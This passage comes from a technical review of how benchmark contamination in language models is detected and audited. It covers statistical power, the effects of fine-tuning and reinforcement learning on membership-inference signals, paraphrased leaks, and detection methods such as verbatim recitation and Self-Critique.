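| MMLU, training split | No | 3 | 0 | 0, 1 unclear |
| MMLU, test split | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DROP, training split | No | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| DROP, test split | No | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 unclear |

LLM Dataset Inference flagged every training split and no test split, regardless of what the models had trained on. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, but always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15. Its three correct detections on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that the method works. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it detects differences in difficulty, style or construction between a benchmark's two splits.

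An auditor can detect this kind of error with a negative control, which means running the same test on a model that cannot have trained on the benchmark. If the test flags that model too, the auditor has reason to distrust the original result. Oren and colleagues ran such a control when they tested MMLU on older models. Zarzecki and colleagues' results include a similar case with a family of Polish models. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training half of a preference-tuning dataset on five base models that had not yet been preference-tuned, so its positive results for later models in the family are hard to interpret.

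LLM Dataset Inference also failed to detect training on one set of medical exam questions in any of the seven medical models that had trained on it. Among models whose training data are not fully disclosed, it often flagged GSM8K, MMLU and DROP as contaminated for the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The false positives on OLMo 2 make the MMLU and DROP flags especially unconvincing. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that documented training data remain the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean.

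### How many items an audit needs

Even with a perfect baseline, an audit can miss contamination if it has too few items. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects contamination of a given size. Shihab and colleagues calculate power from the fraction of items that the model trained on, the strength of the trace that training leaves, and the number of items.

Let $\alpha$ be the exposed fraction, and suppose that a detector's scores follow a distribution $P_0$ on unseen items and $P_1$ on seen ones. A random item from the benchmark then follows the mixture

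$$Q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)P_0 + \alpha P_1$$

This assumes that training on some items does not change the scores of the others. Shared templates can violate that assumption, as the synthetic biographies did. The strength of the trace is the detector's efficacy, the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items in units of the unseen items' standard deviation:

$$e = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma_0}$$

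Exposure shifts the benchmark's average score by $\alpha e$ standard deviations. The average of $m$ independent items has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, so the shift is $\alpha e\sqrt{m}$ standard errors. If the exposed fraction is halved, the audit needs four times as many items to keep this number the same.

For a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor reports contamination only if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors from its clean value. To pass that threshold in 80% of audits, the expected shift must be another 0.841 standard errors, or 2.486 in total. Setting $\alpha e\sqrt{m}$ equal to 2.486 gives

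$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

If the model trained on a fifth of the benchmark ($\alpha = 0.2$) and the efficacy is 0.5, the audit needs about 618 items. The same formula gives the smallest exposed fraction that an audit of a given size can detect with 80% power:

| Efficacy | 30 items | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | none | 79% | 35% |
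| 0.25 | none | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that the audit would be underpowered even if the model had trained on every item. AIME 2024 has 30 items, so at an efficacy of 0.5 an audit can detect contamination only if the model was exposed to more than about 91% of them. This is a serious limit for reinforcement learning studies that use competition problems.

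The same framework applies to the example of 20 exposed questions in 1,000. If a flagged question scores 1 and an unflagged question scores 0, the efficacy is $(0.25-0.05)/\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$, or 0.92. Contamination shifts the expected number of flags by only 0.58 standard errors, so an audit that counted flags would detect it about 14% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take more than 18,000 questions with the same exposed fraction.

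A cleverer test could not make up the difference. Shihab and colleagues prove that any test with a 5% false-positive rate has a power of at most

$$0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}$$

where $\rho$ measures how much the outputs for seen and unseen items differ overall and is never smaller than $e$. For yes-or-no flags, $\rho$ equals $e$. The limit in the example is then 37% for any test that uses only the flags. A detector that used more of the model's output might have a higher $\rho$.

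The formula for $m$ also assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor estimates it from $n_0$ unseen questions, the effective sample size is $1/(1/m + 1/n_0)$, which is always below $n_0$. An auditor with 250 unseen questions could never reach the 618 items in the earlier example, however large the benchmark. If the benchmark and unseen groups were the same size, each would need about 1,236 questions.

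### Replacing the formula with a simulation

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on small open models with known exposure. They split a collection of Wikipedia or news text at random, continued training a model on one half, and kept the other half as non-members. They did this for 12 combinations of model and text, nine of which passed their validity checks, including the blind check on the text alone.

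The formula was too optimistic in all nine cases. It gave sample sizes of between 14 and 72 items for detecting an exposed fraction of 20% with 80% power. In eight cases, audits of that size detected the contamination only 61% to 74% of the time, and the formula's number was typically about 60% of what the audit needed. In the ninth, the audit detected it 1% of the time, because the score that had looked best in the calibration data did not work on the audit data.

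The efficacy was similar in the calibration and audit data in an earlier set of these tests, so it was not the main problem. Shihab and colleagues think that the normal approximation fails for such small samples and that their significance test is somewhat conservative, but they did not test these explanations separately. The formula may be less misleading when the trace is weaker and the calculated number of items is larger. In a different experiment with exact copies of benchmark questions, the formula gave 208 to 371 items, and the number actually needed was within a factor of two each time.

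Their replacement is a planner that simulates the audit. It repeatedly draws scores from labelled seen and unseen items, mixes them in the chosen proportion, and runs the same significance test the auditor will use. It finds the smallest sample that reaches 80% power by a cautious estimate, then checks that size on a separate set of labelled items. If that size fails, the planner tries one and a half times as many items, then twice as many. If no size works, it gives no recommendation.

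The planner recommended a sample size in eight of the nine cases. Its recommendations were one to two times the number of items needed and gave power between 78.5% and 92%. Power clearly reached the target in six of these cases, and the other two were too close to tell. The planner made no recommendation in the ninth case, where the formula had given 22 items for an audit with 1% power. However, the planner requires labelled seen and unseen items for the audited model, which an outside auditor of a closed model rarely has. Such an auditor can at most report which fractions would be detectable for a range of plausible efficacies.

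### What "no evidence of contamination" means

An audit that finds no evidence of contamination has failed to reject its null hypothesis. The benchmark may be clean, or the audit may have had little chance of detecting contamination. Readers can't judge which is more likely unless the auditor also reports the test's statistical power.

Suppose an auditor initially thinks a benchmark is equally likely to be clean or to have leaked 2% of its items. With a 5% false-positive rate and 14% power, the flag-counting audit returns a negative result for 95% of clean benchmarks and 86% of contaminated ones. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of contamination only from 50% to about 48%. With 80% power, the probability would fall to about 17%.

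A test's statistical power depends on the fraction of the benchmark that was exposed, and some methods are not designed for small fractions. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), for example, proposes a test for models that return only text, and excludes cases in which the developer trained on less than half of the suspect data. A negative result from such a test would be weak evidence against a leak of a fifth of a benchmark.

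An auditor also cannot easily replace the significance test with an estimate of the exposed fraction. Shihab and colleagues derive a 95% confidence lower bound on that fraction that requires few assumptions. In their audits of 512 items, the bound was always zero, even when the benchmark was contaminated. They estimate that certifying an exposed fraction of 10% to 20% would require between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

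Oren and colleagues think it unlikely, given their negative results and an experiment with known numbers of copies, that the models they audited had seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. This range may be too low for some of the models. Pythia-1.4B trained on about 15 times as much text as their experimental model, which would make each copy harder to detect.

An audit's power also depends on what the model saw in training. An audit might have 80% power to detect exact copies of questions, but answers alone left no measurable trace in Shihab and colleagues' injection experiment. If answers alone leave no trace at all, the audit will flag a model trained on them no more often than a clean one, however many questions it includes.

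## Fine-tuning on benchmark answers, and reinforcement learning afterwards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a benchmark should leave a clearer trace than pretraining on it, because SFT directly lowers the loss on the answers. The SFT dataset is also small, developers usually train on it several times, and there is little training afterwards that could erase the effect.

Detectors work well on fine-tuned models when the auditor has the exact training text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a score that measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a text. On GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score had an AUC of 0.895 after one pass through news articles and detected 54.1% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate. After three passes, these figures rose to 0.957 and 90.2%. The AUC rose with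 the gap between training loss and test loss, as Yeom and colleagues' analysis would predict. *Win-k* (2025) reports a similar rise for Pythia-160M, although the third pass added little.

### Worked solutions that the auditor has never seen

Most benchmarks publish only questions and short final answers. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a developer who wants to fine-tune one on a benchmark needs worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. The auditor does not have these solutions and cannot score the texts that training made more probable, so the trace premise fails.

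*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests ten detectors in this situation. The researchers took six mathematics and science benchmarks, ranging from 30 problems (each year's AIME) to 674 (OlympiadBench), and randomly split each into members and non-members. For each member question, they sampled 64 solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and kept a correct one. If all 64 were wrong, they kept a wrong one, so some of the contaminated training data was incorrect. QwQ-32B solved 86% of a benchmark's problems on average, but only 57% of those in Minerva Math.

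They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on a mixture of 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each member, so the model saw each member 15 times. The copies made up about 16% of the mixture.

Without the worked solutions, the detectors have to score the audited model's own answers. The model generates eight answers to each question, and the auditor averages their scores. The loss on a model's own output measures its confidence and is closely related to token entropy, so the detectors now test whether the model is more confident on questions it trained on.

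At first, some methods could detect the contamination. The loss had an average AUC of 0.755, Min-K% had 0.750, and the ratio to a reference model had 0.891. Other methods were close to chance even at this stage, including CDD at 0.558, the zlib score at 0.534 and Min-K%++ at 0.496.

The result also depended on which tokens the auditor scored:

| Tokens scored | AUC of the loss |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.522 |
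| Question and response | 0.657 |
| Whole response | 0.755 |
| Reasoning only | 0.750 |
| Text after the reasoning | 0.640 |

The SFT loss leaves out the question's tokens, so even 15 exposures barely changed the model's loss on them. An auditor who computed the loss only on the published questions would have missed the contamination.

### Reinforcement learning on clean problems

Developers of reasoning models often follow SFT with reinforcement learning. To imitate this, the researchers trained the contaminated model with GRPO on problems from DeepMath-103K, after removing any that overlapped with the benchmarks. The first 64 steps covered 4,096 problems, and a longer run of 156 steps covered 10,000. The table shows average AUCs over the six benchmarks.

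| Detector | Before | 64 steps | 110 steps | 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a reference model | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.718 |
| Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.563 | 0.508 |
| Min-K% | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Max-K% | 0.698 | 0.524 | 0.508 | 0.516 |
| CDD | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

After 156 steps, only the reference-based score was clearly better than chance. The researchers expect it to fail too after more GRPO training, and some open reasoning models have trained for far more than 156 steps. Their longest run supports this expectation. After 280 steps on a model with 3 billion parameters, the score's AUC on three sets of competition problems fell from 0.915 to near chance.

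Individual results are noisy because each AIME set has only 15 members and 15 non-members, which gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.1. Each of these small sets counts as much in the average as the larger OlympiadBench. But the decline also appears on OlympiadBench, where the AUC of the loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.694 to 0.592 after 64 steps and to 0.558 after 156.

Detection still worked on some questions after reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro questions about subjects such as law, history and psychology, the AUC of the loss was 0.937 before reinforcement learning and 0.887 afterwards. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it fell from 0.649 to 0.543. Contamination may stay more detectable on questions that need less reasoning, since there are fewer ways to write the answer.

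If the model had forgotten the benchmark, the failure of the detectors would matter less. But most of the inflation survived. These are the average scores of the Qwen model:

| Fine-tuning data | No reinforcement learning | 64 steps of GRPO on clean problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Clean examples and members | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Difference | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |

The contaminated model after GRPO scored 7.1 points above the clean model before GRPO, but that difference includes the clean model's own gain from reinforcement learning, so it overstates the inflation. When both models are compared after GRPO, the difference is 5.0 points, or 57% of the original inflation. For the Llama model, the difference between the contaminated and clean versions was 7.4 points before GRPO and 6.3 after.

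The researchers also checked whether further training on clean data would have the same effect. Four more passes of clean SFT left the contaminated model's average score at 47.5%, and the losses of members and non-members still differed. So neither forgetting nor the extra clean data explains why the detectors failed, which suggests that the cause is how GRPO trains a model.

### How GRPO updates a model

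GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. If $G$ answers earn the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each of them 1 or 0, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct, none is better than the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

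The algorithm then adjusts the model using these answers. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, divided by the probability that the token had when the model sampled it. Each token then contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

GRPO's objective averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, then over all questions. The term $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes the model for differing from a reference version of itself. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

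Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once a token in a correct answer has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so the token adds nothing to the gradient until the next round of samples. The same applies to a token in a wrong answer once it has become 20% less probable. Clipping keeps training stable by preventing large changes. In correct answers, it mainly limits unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can't reach it, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1.

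### Why clipping might hide the contamination

The loss detector relies on a gap, since the model's answers to non-members have a higher loss than its answers to members. Let $\delta_x$ be the change, over one update, in the average loss of the model's correct answers to question $x$. The gap narrows if $\delta_x$ is lower on average for non-members. For a small update of size $\eta$, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* derives

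$$\delta_x = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde{A}_t\Big] + \eta\,\text{Cov}\Big(\ell,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde{A}_t\Big) + O(\eta^2)$$

The expectation and covariance are over the correct answers the model might write before the update. Each answer has loss $\ell$ and length $T$. $\tilde{A}_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ after weighting and clipping, minus the average of this value over all tokens the model could have chosen at that point.

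The first term is the direct effect of training, which makes the tokens in correct answers more probable and so lowers the loss on those answers. The covariance term reflects changes in which correct answers the model tends to write. If training reinforces unusual, high-loss answers most strongly, they become more common and the average loss rises, while the opposite happens if it reinforces them less than other correct answers.

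The argument begins with RAFT, a simpler method that samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest, without clipping. An unusual correct answer often passes through points where the model would usually go wrong, so RAFT raises its probability strongly. This makes the covariance term positive, especially for non-members, because the model's correct answers to unfamiliar questions vary more. The direct effect is also larger for non-members, but it lowers their loss, so the two effects roughly cancel and the gap between members and non-members stays about the same.

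Clipping upsets this balance. Unusual answers contain more unlikely tokens, so clipping blocks more of the update on them. The model then shifts towards its more typical answers. Since it started with more unusual answers to non-members, its loss on non-members falls further, and the gap between members and non-members narrows.

The theorem establishes only the formula for $\delta_x$. The rest of the argument depends on plausible but unproved claims about how strongly each term differs between members and non-members. The derivation for GRPO also leaves out the penalty and the division by the standard deviation. A more serious simplification is the "tabular" setting, in which the model has a separate adjustable value for each possible next token after every possible beginning. Training on one question then cannot affect the answers to any other, so the researchers assume that reinforcement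 learning uses the benchmark questions, both members and non-members. In the main experiment, however, reinforcement learning used only other problems, which would have left the gap unchanged in a tabular model. The theorem therefore cannot explain how the effect spreads from those problems to the benchmark.

The experiments with and without clipping are stronger evidence. RAFT++ is a version of RAFT that adds the probability ratio and clipping.

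| Training after contamination | Clipping | AUC of the loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.755 | – |
| RAFT | No | 0.775 | +0.020 |
| RAFT++ | Yes | 0.576 | −0.179 |
| RAFT++ | No | 0.744 | −0.011 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.613 | −0.142 |
| GRPO | No | 0.733 | −0.022 |

Both methods hid the contamination when they used clipping, but otherwise had little effect on how detectable it was. Training without clipping is less stable, and the researchers stopped a run early if the model was about to collapse, so the unclipped models may have had fewer steps in which to change. But after 156 steps, RAFT had left the AUC at 0.734 while GRPO had reduced it to 0.508, so a difference in training length probably does not explain the whole result.

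GRPO also lowered the entropy of the model's answers, and the researchers suspect that this is the immediate reason contamination became harder to detect. Detectors that score a model's own answers depend on differences in confidence, which are harder to see if the model grows more confident about everything. It is less clear whether GRPO also removed the signs of training on the original worked solutions, so an auditor who had those solutions might still find that the model's loss on them is unusually low.

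### Fine-tuning a model that already reasons

In the second experiment, contamination was the last stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned four models that had already learned to write long reasoning, using only member questions with worked solutions, for seven passes. The table shows average scores before and after this fine-tuning, and the AUCs of two detectors on the contaminated models.

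| Model | Score before | Score after | Loss | Ratio to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.626 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.552 | 0.522 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.554 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.602 | 0.656 |

Scores rose by as much as 11.8 points, yet the researchers describe the detectors' results as near random guessing. Some average AUCs are clearly above 0.5, but they include the tiny AIME sets. On OlympiadBench, which has 337 questions in each group, the AUC of the loss was between 0.498 and 0.579.

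Here no later training could have erased the trace. Fine-tuning had lowered the loss on members and non-members by a similar amount, so the specificity premise failed. The researchers conclude that the models had learned something general about how to solve such questions instead of memorising particular solutions. Wei and colleagues had found a related effect with synthetic biographies.

Under this explanation, the gain may not all be inflation. If the models also improved on the unseen half of each benchmark, part of the gain was real improvement on questions of that kind, like the gain Spiesberger and colleagues found on the unseen half of MuSR. That improvement would still make the models look better at reasoning in general than they are. Separate scores for the two halves would show how much of the gain came from each.

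The models' existing ability to reason may not fully explain why detection was harder here than in the first experiment. The learning rate was a quarter as high, and the models were trained on each member seven times instead of 15. Shi and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate alone can greatly weaken detection. Detection also depended on the kind of question. On the non-scientific questions from MMLU-Pro, the loss still had an AUC of 0.758 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.696 for the Llama model.

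Mixing clean examples with the members also reduced the gain in score. The Llama model's average rose by 6.9 points instead of 11.8, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average fell slightly, from 54.4% to 53.7%.

### Inflation that fades and returns

Contamination during pretraining can have little visible effect until the model is trained further. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied this by continuing the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3. They trained each on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens also contained five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP. Matching clean runs omitted these copies.

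The contaminated models' scores jumped when training reached the test items, especially on code, and then gradually fell back. After the remaining 23 billion tokens, their scores did not differ consistently from those of the clean models. This agrees with the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues observed.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave the contaminated and clean models the same further training on the benchmarks' training questions, without any test items. Some models received SFT on worked solutions, and others received GRPO with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The difference between contaminated and clean models reappeared. It exceeded 2 points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. It was larger after SFT than after GRPO in every model except the smallest.

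These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each one. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so at an accuracy of 50% the 95% interval that Kocyigit and Yildirim use extends almost 4 points either way. That interval doesn't include chance variation between training runs. A single difference of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence, and the main evidence is that the results are similar across models and tasks.

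Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, to find out whether the models had become better at mathematics and programming in general. After SFT, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller one on GSMPlus and HumanEval. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turns leaked data into more general ability. The HumanEval result is stronger evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because a model could do better on GSMPlus by remembering the original GSM8K questions.

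As models got larger, the advantage on GSM8K relative to that on GSMPlus grew after SFT, but shrank and even became negative after GRPO.

SFT on clean data does not always strengthen the effect of earlier contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained small models with different amounts of the MATH test set in their data, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training questions. Fine-tuning could help or hurt performance on the test set, depending on how much of the test set the model had seen. It lowered the loss on altered problems in 14 of 17 conditions, so the models were learning to solve new problems. But they also forgot memorised test solutions, and in small models this could outweigh the improvement and raise the loss on the test set.

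GRPO seems to have opposite effects in the two main studies. It reduced the inflation from 8.8 to 5.0 points in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, but raised it from about zero to more than 2 points in most of Kocyigit and Yildirim's models. The different starting points probably explain much of this. In the first study, the model had just trained repeatedly on worked solutions, so the contamination was already having its full effect on the score. In the second, training on billions of tokens of other text had hidden the effect, and reinforcement learning on questions from the same benchmarks made it reappear, whereas the first study's reinforcement learning used more general mathematics problems.

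An auditor has to decide which version of a model to test. Comparing only the scores of Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models would have suggested that contamination had no effect. The contaminated reasoning models would have seemed clean if only the final version had been tested with the loss. The first study therefore recommends that developers release checkpoints from each stage, while Kocyigit and Yildirim recommend auditing after post-training. Doing both would cover more cases. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not run any detectors, so it is unknown whether the difference in loss returns along with the difference in score.

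### Paraphrased test items

Training on a reworded test item leaves a weaker trace on the original wording, although the model may still learn the answer. Translation can weaken the trace further. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes Chinese translations of MATH-500 problems that the developers found in candidate training data and removed before training. Some asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The translated problems shared almost no word sequences with the benchmark, so a search for matching text would have missed them, and a low loss on the English question would be weak evidence that a model had trained on them.

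Paraphrased test questions can get into training data by accident, as a case from July 2026 shows. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose developers included paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks in a late stage of pretraining. After the release, people examining the published dataset found that it also contained paraphrased test questions, in English and German, from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. GPQA has no training set, but its single file has the default label "train", and the developers' software selected files by that label. The same error added three other benchmarks to the dataset.

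The developers had been tracking benchmark scores during training and saw nothing unusual. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions entered. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and a science and mathematics section of MMLU by 9.0. Measuring how much of the GPQA rise came from the leak would require a second training run without the leaked questions. The developers withdrew their GPQA results and now check each data source against a list of approved files. They also screen for overlapping word sequences, but the Nemotron examples suggest that this screening would miss many paraphrases and translations.

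### Looking at what the model writes

When the loss is uninformative, an auditor can look for other signs of memorised answers. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes making the model answer without any written reasoning, because a model that works through a problem can reach the right answer without having memorised it. The auditor then compares the model's accuracy on the benchmark and on a cleaned reference set. A much lower accuracy on the reference set suggests contamination if the two sets are equally difficult, which is the baseline premise applied to accuracy instead of loss.

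A model's output may also contain details that the model could have learned only from the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for such details on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

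Some of these requirements might be good guesses. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges. The difference between the two models is better evidence, although a more capable model might also guess better, and another model did the counting.

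Verbatim recitation is less ambiguous evidence of contamination. The same study gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them continue writing after they had answered. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, and neither was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K. One recited problem included a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% of the same benchmarks, respectively.

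Reciting a benchmark item is strong evidence that a model has seen it, but failing to recite it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't. The effect of exposure on scores is also hard to measure. Marking every recited item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, but the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that a developer who fine-tunes a contaminated base model only on clean data may still end up with an inflated score.

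## Benchmark questions used as reinforcement learning problems

GRPO on clean problems can hide contamination from an earlier stage, but benchmark questions can also be among the reinforcement learning problems themselves, as many ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's data. How much of a trace this exposure leaves in a model's likelihoods depends on whether the auditor scores the published question, the benchmark's reference solution, or the model's own answers, though researchers often argue that it leaves none.

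### What RLVR makes more likely

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on its own answers, so it does not directly train the model to assign higher likelihood to a benchmark's questions or reference solutions. The premise that training on a benchmark leaves a trace in the likelihood of its text therefore fails for both, unless RLVR changes their likelihood as a side effect.

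Reinforcement learning makes the model's own answers more likely when they earn a reward. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a benchmark question and six are correct. The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The update makes the six correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero. The last column below adds up the absolute values of the eight advantages, a rough measure of how strongly the question affects the update.

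| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A question can leave a reward-driven trace only at steps where the model gets some answers right and some wrong. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct 43% of the time. At a 99% solve rate, this rises to 92%. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops questions from the batch when the answers are all right or all wrong. A developer could therefore train on a question the model has already mastered and leave almost no evidence. This would also inflate the score very little, since the model was already solving the question.

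### The loss on the reference solution

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, tested whether RLVR has a side effect on the reference solution. They chose 128 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Qwen2-7B had solved each one in some but not all of 32 attempts. They put 64 of these into a pool of 640 reinforcement learning problems and held out the rest. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model on reference solutions, with the same number of exposures. The table shows how well two scores on the reference solution separated the problems used in training from the held-out ones.

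| Training | Passes | AUC of the loss | AUC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR | 1 | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR | 2 | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Over two passes, RLVR raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56 nats for members, making the model less likely to write them, whereas detectors test for a decrease in loss. The loss rose almost equally for non-members, and the gap between the groups stayed below 0.01 nats.

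The model's accuracy showed some sign of exposure, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the resulting gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. More than half of the change in the gap came from the decline on non-members.

Training for more than two passes may leave a small trace. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems from MATH for up to 60 passes. The loss on the reference answer had an AUC between 0.562 and 0.582 on their four models, slightly but consistently above chance, perhaps because some of the correct answers that training reinforced resembled the reference. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the loss identified less than 1% of the training problems.

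The trace is missing because of what the reward measures. When the reward depends on the reference text, reinforcement learning can affect members and non-members differently. Dai and colleagues also studied an auditing method that trains the suspect model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reconstructing the reference text. They applied it to a model that had already undergone SFT on the members. The extra training made the model worse at predicting the solutions overall, but on AIME problems the decline was about 0.18 nats smaller for members.

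### Entropy collapse

The likelihood of the model's own answers is an unreliable sign of exposure, because RLVR makes models more confident in general. It can cause entropy collapse, a sharp fall in token entropy, often early in training. Suppose a model solves one type of problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40% of the time. If algebra gives the right answer more often, RLVR shifts probability towards it. If the split becomes 95% to 5%, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, even though geometry often worked too.

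A model answers every question with the same weights, so a preference for algebra and habits of notation, layout and phrasing carry over to similar problems that were not in training. Low entropy is then a trace of training, but it is not specific to the questions used in training.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured how much of this collapse is common to seen and unseen questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps (about six passes through the data) and sampled many answers to each question at several checkpoints. They counted the three-part sequences (3-grams) that appeared in at least half of the answers to the same question, and kept those that expressed a step of symbolic reasoning, such as part of an equation.

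| Training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences, seen questions | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Repeated sequences, unseen questions | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

The increase on unseen questions was about 70% as large as the increase on seen ones. If a model answers a benchmark question in much the same way every time, an auditor therefore cannot infer that the model saw the question in training without knowing how consistently it answers comparable unseen questions.

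After RLVR, the answers to most training questions still fell into two to four groups when Zhang and colleagues sorted them by their repeated reasoning steps. The answers formed at most two groups for 45% of seen questions, compared with 22% of unseen ones. Answers to unseen questions also converge, so a detector has to pick up the extra convergence on seen ones.

### RL-MIA and Self-Critique

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA to test whether detectors can identify problems a model saw during reinforcement learning. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a training set of 46,000 mathematics problems. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which are unlikely to have been in a model's pretraining data. In Knights & Knaves (K&K), the solver works out who is lying, and in SAT, the solver finds true-or-false values that satisfy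 a set of conditions. For each kind, they included 50 puzzles in training and left out another 50. The AIME problems appeared twice in training and the included puzzles three times.

Their detector, Self-Critique, allows for the general fall in entropy by testing whether the model can move away from its first solution:

1. Ask the model the question and record its greedy answer, with the token entropy at each position. Call this sequence $E_1$.
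2. Show the model its first answer, ask for a solution that follows a different line of reasoning, and record the entropies $E_2$ of the new greedy answer.
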